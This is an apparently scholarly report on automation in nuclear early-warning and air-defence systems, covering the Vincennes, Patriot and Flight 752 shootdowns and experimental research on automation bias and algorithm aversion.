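On an ordinary day, a shared fault that causes just one false alarm in ten removes nearly all the value of the second sensor. If every false alarm were shared, the second sensor would add nothing and the figures would match those in the top row. Officers who didn't know about the shared fault would still rely on the second row and believe that an attack was more likely than not, when the true chance was about 1 in 28.

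To fix the problem, the Soviet military apparently began in 1984 to keep a satellite over the Atlantic that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflected sunlight could not blind it and the other satellites at once. But they all still relied on infrared, and a fault in shared software could have misled them together. Radar works on different physical principles, which is why a 1972 Soviet plan had called for it as a second layer.

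### Machine learning in warning systems

American officials have repeatedly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have jointly affirmed the principle. Most of these promises concern the decision to fire. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, as saying that AI "should not be in the loop" on the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon also promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, as well as those critical to carrying it out. Neither statement rules out machine learning in the software that turns sensor data into a warning. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

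Russia has moved towards giving warnings more weight. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive attack by aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons. The incoming weapons do not have to be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the doctrine may be meant mainly to keep opponents guessing and that Russia still follows its old practice of waiting. But he thinks a real shift to launch on warning would make every false alarm more dangerous.

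Machine learning is hard to use for this job because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train a program on test launches, space launches and simulations. A program trained on simulated attacks might well have given a very high probability of attack for the test data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. Data from days without an attack can also have gaps. Oko's first nine months of full service, for example, would have provided no training data from an autumn equinox.

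Testing is just as hard. To be 95 percent sure that a system averages less than one false alarm every ten years, engineers would need to run it for about 30 years without a false alarm. They cannot measure how often it would detect a real attack.

The program's confidence score can't make up for this. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the cases rated at 90 percent turn out to be real. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern image classifiers were often overconfident. Engineers can correct this with further data, but the correction holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and a false alarm that gets past every filter is probably something new.

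Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead if the training data contained a larger share of attacks than occurs in reality. A program might be trained on equal numbers of attacks and quiet days, because it would learn little about attacks if it saw almost none. If the true chance of attack is 1 in 100,000, a score of 99.9 percent from that program corresponds to a probability of about 1 percent. The "highest" reliability rating that Oko gave Petrov had a similar weakness, because it reflected how well the signal matched a launch but not how rare launches were.

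Fusion, the merging of data from several sensors into one picture, can hide a shared fault. Suppose a satellite mistakes a reflection for a launch, and the software directs a radar to search along the predicted path with a lower detection threshold. The radar picks up noise there, and the software records a match. An officer would see a track confirmed by satellite and radar, although the radar would have reported nothing without the satellite's false detection. The officer could discover this only if the display showed the source of each piece of evidence, or if the radar's own data arrived by a separate line.

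Even so, better fusion would probably reduce false alarms. American satellites already compared each bright spot with the same place ten seconds before and after, because a missile moves and most reflections do not. Software could also work out where the sun is and give less weight to any apparent launch on the line of reflection. Forden and colleagues pointed out that Russia had built a detailed record of natural backgrounds by sending nearly all its raw satellite data to the ground, and that this record could make future systems more accurate. Machine learning is well suited to such data, which is plentiful and real.

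Some errors happen because information doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995, a research rocket launched from Norway set off an alarm in Russia's warning system. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar operators had probably not received the notice. A program that matched radar tracks against announced launches could have identified the rocket immediately. Satellites helped in this case too, because Russia's were watching the American missile fields and could show that nothing had launched.

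Chatham House accepts that more automation is coming, and notes that programmers could write Petrov's rule about five missiles into the software. They could not write rules for situations that nobody has thought of. Fewer false alarms would also leave operators with less experience of them. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet systems among the things that kept the country safe, because operators were used to malfunctions and tended to suspect one. If fusion cut the illustrative sensor's false alarms from one a year to one in ten years, an alarm on an ordinary day would still be false about 96 times in 100, but most officers on duty would never have seen one before.

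## Aircraft shot down by air-defence crews: Vincennes, Patriot and Flight 752

An air-defence crew has to decide whether to shoot, whereas Petrov only had to report whether he believed an alarm. The crew often has just a minute or two to decide, with no superior able to catch a mistake. In 1988, 2003 and 2020, such crews killed 469 people aboard four aircraft that posed no threat to them.

These crews identify aircraft mainly by radar and by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which a ship or battery sends a coded question and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III.

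### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that could track several hundred aircraft at once and recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's memories in the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

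| Time (GMT) | Distance, nautical miles | Recorded altitude, feet | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Another operator sees a military IFF code and announces an F-14 fighter; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
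| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, the captain starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

The F-14 label came from an IFF reader that was pointing at the wrong place. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield. The symbol on the radar screen moved with the aircraft, but the reader had to be moved by hand, and for almost 90 seconds it kept collecting replies from the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered with a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with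 Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computer, which matched replies to individual aircraft, recorded only a Mode III code for Flight 655.

A sailor checked the airline timetable and did not find the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the US Navy, attributes this to a dark control room, confusion over time zones and the flight's 27-minute delay. The crew's experience also gave it reason to expect a military aircraft. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights crossed the region in one week that July.

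### The descent that never happened

Flight 655 climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. But in the last half-minute the petty officer who coordinated tactical information repeatedly announced over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown that it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the altitude on the screen directly in front of him. Rogers was watching the speedboats on a large display that could not show altitude.

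Two Navy medical specialists told Fogarty that this might be "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The petty officer was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to dive. Fogarty also suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the petty officer was reading out the distance, which really was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude.

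Rogers had a third explanation, which *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) examined in detail. American ships shared radar data, and each aircraft had a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the number 4474, while the frigate Sides gave it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another ship then assigned 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending more than 100 miles away. Rogers recalled asking, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed in the number and, on this account, read out the A-6's data instead of Flight 655's.

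Cox presents this as fact, but the evidence is mixed. The tapes show that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty concluded that no two aircraft had shared a number at the same time, but somebody could still have typed an old one. However, 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, before the altitude reports to Rogers went wrong. Mixed-up numbers could have started the belief in a descent, since some sailors remembered a descent at about 20 miles, but they cannot explain why the reports continued. The theory also depends heavily on the memory of Rogers, who had a strong interest in it.

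Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a point in Rogers's favour from Rogers's own book. The medical team wrote in a draft that it was "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate consoles had all misread their displays in the same way. This argument is weak because they were listening to the same circuit and so did not reach their conclusions separately. The outcome also influenced their memories. Several of them recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

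The false information then reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first announced, incorrectly, that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour.

### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

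Fogarty's report does not support the claim that the Vincennes crew rejected a correct machine identification, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Crowe wrote in his review of the report that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civilian air routes. The crew did make an error of commission when they believed one false machine reading, the stray Mode II code.

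The claim is right about the altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis computer's data. Rogers's air-warfare adviser testified that the data meant nothing to him at that point, because he was reacting to people he knew and thought reliable. This looks more like too much trust in colleagues than distrust of the computer, since he never compared their reports with its data.

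Fogarty's superiors disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and gave the adviser a letter of censure. Crowe had the letter withdrawn. He argued that even without the F-14 label and the false report of a descent, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft coming straight at him and ignoring his warnings. Crowe was defending a captain's decision, but he had a point. Nothing on the displays would have changed "assumed enemy" to "airliner", so a person had to draw that conclusion.

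Commander David Carlson of the Sides, a much less sophisticated ship about 18 miles away, noticed that the aircraft was climbing, emitted no fighter radar and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He decided that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had a better picture than he did. Carlson could not see the Aegis displays, but his trust in the system kept his correct judgement from reaching Rogers.

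Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large displays and making the IFF reader follow the selected aircraft, which would correct two faults. He also wanted radio warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, so that pilots would know which aircraft was being warned. Seven of the ten warnings to Flight 655 had gone out on a military frequency. He recommended no change to the rules on when to fire. Cox is more critical and points out that Rogers had chased the speedboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, and better displays would not have prevented that.

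Such mistakes continued after the repairs. In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, mistook an American F/A-18 for an enemy missile and shot it down over the Red Sea; both aviators ejected.

### Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot system repeatedly misidentified friendly aircraft. Fox News summarises three incidents from a Pentagon report:

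| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | British Tornado | A Patriot battery took it for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew |
| 24 March | American F-16 | A Patriot radar tracked it as hostile; the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it |
| 2 April | American F/A-18 | Patriot missiles shot it down, killing the pilot |

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking anybody for permission.

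The British board of inquiry, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide instead of those Iraq might have. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, and the crew received no cockpit warning. The battery could not see the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had also never loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, although a transponder without power would probably not have answered in that mode either.

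The IFF query was a weaker check than it seemed, because the computer had already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. When the crew asked again and got no reply, they were seeing the same fault a second time. The independent information was on the other batteries' screens, which the crew could not see.

According to the board, the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their exercises had covered generic threats but not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, also argues that a deliberate pause could have saved the aircraft, since nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. This is an unusually clear error of commission, because the crew acted on a wrong classification when waiting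 a minute or two would probably have prevented the shootdown.

Eleven days later, Patriot shot down the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. The US military concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, writes that interference between radars had made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. In his account, an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready so that they could fire if necessary, but the system was in auto-fire mode and launched as soon as it could. The missiles then hit White's jet. The crew was supposed to be able to veto a launch, but had no time to do so because they did not realise that readying the launchers would also make them fire.

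The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles, nearly a third of all the missiles on the screens. Engineers had designed Patriot for a Soviet attack on Europe, in which a much larger share of the tracks would have been hostile.

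SpaceNews reported that the board's main criticism was that Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators had too small a part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor IFF and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that of other sensors. These problems were not new, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that a known weakness had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

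### Hawley on supervising an automatic weapon

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot early in its history. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army asked him to find out why Patriot operators had not been more vigilant. He describes the results in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Hawley argues that the Army had changed the operators' job without noticing. As the software took over tracking, classification and firing, operators went from controlling the system to supervising it. Hawley considers supervision harder, although planners assumed it was easier and needed less training. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and when it fails they have seconds to notice, work out what it has got wrong and act. To do so, they must understand how the software classifies aircraft and which ordinary flights it tends to confuse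 with missiles. Patriot crews had mostly practised set drills, in which the correct response to a missile symbol was to engage it. Tests had already revealed some of the classification errors, but not every operator was taught about them.

He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the manual calls for human control. The Defense Science Board's advice to give operators a larger role would therefore help only if they have information the computer lacks or can recognise when its answer is implausible. Otherwise the Army would only be adding a button press that delays its response to real missiles by a few seconds.

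Training has limits, but more of it might still have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who were fully trained by the standards of the time. Even an expert would have struggled to identify an aircraft with a dead transponder from a battery without a data link. But an expert might have known that a jet descending towards a nearby air base can look like an anti-radiation missile, and so have waited for the track to change.

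Britain concentrated on repairing what it controlled. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted a working IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Either could have alerted the Tornado's crew, who would then have followed the procedure for returning without IFF. The US Army controlled the classification criteria and firing rules, so the British board could only send its report and ask liaison officers to follow up. In 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that the Army had made some improvements to training but still relied too much on drills and did not keep people in the job long enough to become expert.

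### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737, killing all 176 people on board. Five days earlier an American drone strike had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran had just fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation, and its air-defence crews were expecting cruise missiles in return. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization gave the official account in its final report of March 2021.

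| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:00 | Iran fires missiles at bases in Iraq |
| Later that night | The air-defence unit moves a short distance, and its crew does not realign the radar properly |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off, almost an hour late |
| 06:14 | The operator detects it, reports a target, gets no answer and fires |
| 06:15 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18 | The aircraft crashes |

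The unit used a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system whose radar and missiles sit on one vehicle. After a move, the crew has to tell the system which way is north, and this crew got it wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the south-east, where the international airport is, but the operator's screen showed it coming from the west, the direction from which an American attack was likely. The radar was working and gave the correct distance. Only the bearings were wrong, and they made a routine departure look like the attack the crew was waiting for.

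The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules did not allow an operator to fire without reaching the centre. This was a better safeguard than the Patriot battery had, but it failed because the operator fired anyway.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The official report implies he had a little longer, though still less than a minute between detection and launch. Some of the information on the screen did not fit a cruise missile, which usually flies low and level. This target was climbing, as Flight 655 had been. The second launch is harder to excuse because it came about half a minute after the first, and the operator seems to have used that time only to confirm that the target was still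 flying.

Iran's account deserves some suspicion because Iran was investigating its own armed forces, after denying for three days that they were responsible. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found nothing to suggest that the attack was premeditated. It accepted Iran's basic sequence of events but complained that Iran had not explained why the radar was misaligned, why the link failed or why nobody had closed the airspace. Several other airliners had left Tehran safely that morning.

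An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023 and gave the longest sentence to the unit's commander. The verdict treats the shootdown mainly as disobedience, but the unit's radar was also misaligned with north, and obeying orders about firing would not have fixed that. Outside Iran, reform has concentrated on keeping airliners away from conflict zones. Canada started the Safer Skies programme to share warnings about these zones and encourage governments to close their airspace sooner. Closing the airspace would have saved Flight 752 despite the radar error, but it depends on governments that are often reluctant to admit danger. In December 2024 Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner that was trying to land at Grozny during a drone attack, and 38 people died.

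### Would less trust have helped?

A general attitude of trust or scepticism towards machines does not help operators identify which reading is wrong. Trusting the machine less, as the Patriot shootdowns might suggest, would probably have saved the Tornado but could have made things worse on the Vincennes. Sailors who doubted Aegis would have relied even more on what their colleagues were shouting, when the recorded climb was the best evidence they had. Doubt would have helped them only with the stray IFF code. The Iranian operator who fired on Flight 752 needed to disbelieve the bearing and believe the climb, although both came from the same radar.

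Specific checks could have exposed these errors. Rogers's adviser could have looked at his screen. The Iranian crew could have found their radar's error before Flight 752 took off by checking where it placed an aircraft whose position they knew, such as an earlier departure from the airport. The Patriot crew needed a data link more than they needed a different attitude. Laboratory experiments, described in a later section, can measure how much people rely on a machine's advice. In these three cases, it mattered at least as much whether a second source of information existed and whether anyone had practised using it.

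Holding fire can also get people killed. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet approached the American frigate Stark in the same waters. The Stark's crew had been tracking the jet but did not shoot, and it fired two missiles that killed 37 sailors. The Navy then told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing, and Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired.

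## Experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice

Inquiries into shootdowns cover only cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often people follow wrong advice from a machine, or how often they would have made the same mistake without it. Experimenters can measure both by building an aid designed to fail. People followed wrong advice about two times in three in one well-known study and about one time in twelve in another. Much of the difference probably comes from how the experimenters set up the task.

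### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the map and gauges were always right.

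Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3 percent. Students with the aid also obeyed 65 percent of the wrong instructions (errors of commission), and nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six, although the map or gauges would have shown them the mistake.

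Even so, the aid improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 on which the aid was right, and about 6 fewer among the 12 on which it was wrong. If every mistake were equally harmful, and people relied on a worse aid just as much, these figures imply that the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong on about one event in five. If a mistake caused by the aid did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit would be about one in forty, and this aid would have done more harm than good. An army that judges targeting software by its average accuracy is in effect assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful.

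The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. But those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. They seem to have relied on the aid to do the monitoring without believing that it was especially good at it.

Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During the simulated flights, the computer falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

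Pilots' memories may also be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in another simulator experiment that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" signs they had expected but that had not appeared. Sailors on the Vincennes similarly remembered a descent that never happened. Operators may therefore honestly give investigators a wrong account of what they checked.

### Accurate aids and unchecked errors

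Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of people working with automated aids. They found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied (quoted by Kahn and colleagues).

This is probably because checking takes effort and rarely turns up an error when the aid is good. If each check takes five minutes and the aid is wrong one time in five, an operator finds an error for every 25 minutes of checking. If the aid is wrong one time in 200, finding an error takes almost 17 hours, and most people will stop checking long before then. They also get little practice in recognising errors.

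More accurate software can still let fewer errors through even if its users catch a smaller share of them, so this is no reason for armies to prefer worse software. If a program is wrong 20 times in 100 and its users catch 15 of the errors, five get through, compared with two for a program that is wrong twice in 100 and whose users catch neither error. The danger is that commanders will rely on a human check that has stopped working, and so let the program nominate targets they would not otherwise trust it with.

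Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, although many specialists had thought it occurs only when people are doing several things at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to check. Deciding whether a man is a fighter is much more like diagnosis than like watching a gauge.

Some of the clearest results come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience gave only partial protection, as very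 experienced radiologists still dropped from 82 to 46 percent. The experiment's figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so part of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes wrong advice more persuasive than a bare label would, but the studies it found had not tested this.

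In experiments with prescribing software, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that those who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong. Unexpectedly, harder cases and interruptions made no difference to these errors in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

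*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using a guide to its features. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

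People with the least knowledge or experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Complete beginners are wary of AI, while people who know a lot about it have learned when to doubt it.

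The curve is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The differences are only a few percentage points, and just 25 of about 9,000 people were at the top end, with both knowledge questions answered correctly. The survey also measures how readily people take advice, which is different from over-relying on a machine, because people who changed their answer often changed it to the right one.

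Participants were also about three percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. These rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, which the experimenters described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and it was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants got no advice.

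The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
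| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because one counts all rounds and the other counts only those in which the advice was wrong. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so leaving those out roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They are the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong.

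The figure of about 45 percent for rejecting right advice is probably misleading. The researchers counted 229 such rejections among the cadets, but only about 258 of the 516 rounds can have had right advice, so cadets would have had to reject it almost nine times in ten. Much more likely, many of them had already identified the aircraft correctly and agreed with the advice. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, and the totals suggest that the researchers counted people who were right from the start as rejecting the machine. If so, the experiment does not show that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the two groups were equally prone to it.

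The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger. It may even understate the gap, because wrong advice can only mislead people who would otherwise have answered correctly, and the civilians had fewer right answers. But the practice scores suggest that the gap could simply reflect skill. Cadets could do the task, while civilians scored 52 percent with only two possible answers, barely better than guessing, and so had little reason to defend their choice. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

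Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training deserves some of the credit, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person. However, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. This fits poorly with the idea that AI education protected the cadets. It also doesn't support the curve in the larger survey, although Kahn and colleagues tested only for a steady rise or fall, not for a hump.

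Several limits make it hard to apply the results to a command post. Cadets are students, not serving officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots than when the cadets answered three years later. The test could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Participants also faced no consequences for mistakes.

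Perhaps the most important limit is that participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Skitka's students saw the aid's instructions while they were still deciding what to do, which may largely explain why they obeyed 65 percent of the wrong ones. An officer reviewing a target that software has nominated usually sees the machine's answer first, so the 8.3 percent rate is probably too optimistic for that job.

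### Soldiers who prefer a human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real targeting. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a targeting system that is in military use. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's security blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the machine's recommendation reduced it and led to more thoughtful decisions.

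This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not automatically defer to targeting software. But accepting a machine's advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good. An explanation could increase officers' willingness to approve wrong targets as much as correct ones.

One of the blog's readers noted that the result fits poorly with press reports from the war in Gaza, in which Israeli officers approved machine-generated targets within seconds. Both could be accurate, because a soldier who knows that researchers are watching has good reason to take care, while an officer on shift follows the unit's procedures and has a queue of targets waiting. Kahn and colleagues accept that if a military's rules require people to trust software more than it deserves, the harm comes from the organisation and would not appear in a test of individual bias. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also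 distinguishes these systems' influence on human responses from their effect on the scale and speed of attacks. An officer who is suitably sceptical of one recommendation may become less sceptical after reviewing a hundred.

Machine advice had no significant effect in either round of an experiment reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. Students at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched video clips while playing the gunner of a remote weapon covering a patrol. A person appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, and the student decided whether to shoot. Software labels on the screen were right, wrong or absent. In the first round 54 students watched clear footage, and in the second 27 watched blurred footage.

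The students ignored the software even when it could have helped them. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimated that, with clear footage, about 94 percent of students would decide correctly when a person in uniform produced a rifle, but only 32 percent would when the object was the camera. About two in three would therefore have shot someone for holding a camera, and correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. Most students were confident that they had chosen correctly even when they had not. Only 27 students took part in the blurred round, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students in that round also said more often that the labels had influenced them.

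The Australian students thought they could see for themselves, whereas the radiologists faced images that are hard to interpret. People may decide how much to rely on a machine by how sure they are of their own judgment, which is a poor guide when they are sure but wrong.

### Testing remedies

Telling people to check a machine's advice does not seem to help much. In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students using the same simulated cockpit. Some students were told to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "verify" beside each instruction. Others worked in pairs. None of these measures significantly reduced errors of either kind.

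The pairs' failure matters because armed forces often rely on a second person to catch mistakes. Skitka's co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not give the instruments their full attention, but a second officer in a command post usually has other work too. People also tend to try less hard when they share responsibility for a task.

One kind of training did help. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. That is a useful reduction, but they still obeyed more than two in five. The training had no effect on errors of omission, probably because operators can learn to distrust a message on a screen, but an error of omission occurs when no message appears.

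Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A rule that holds the approving officer responsible will not necessarily make the officer check more carefully.

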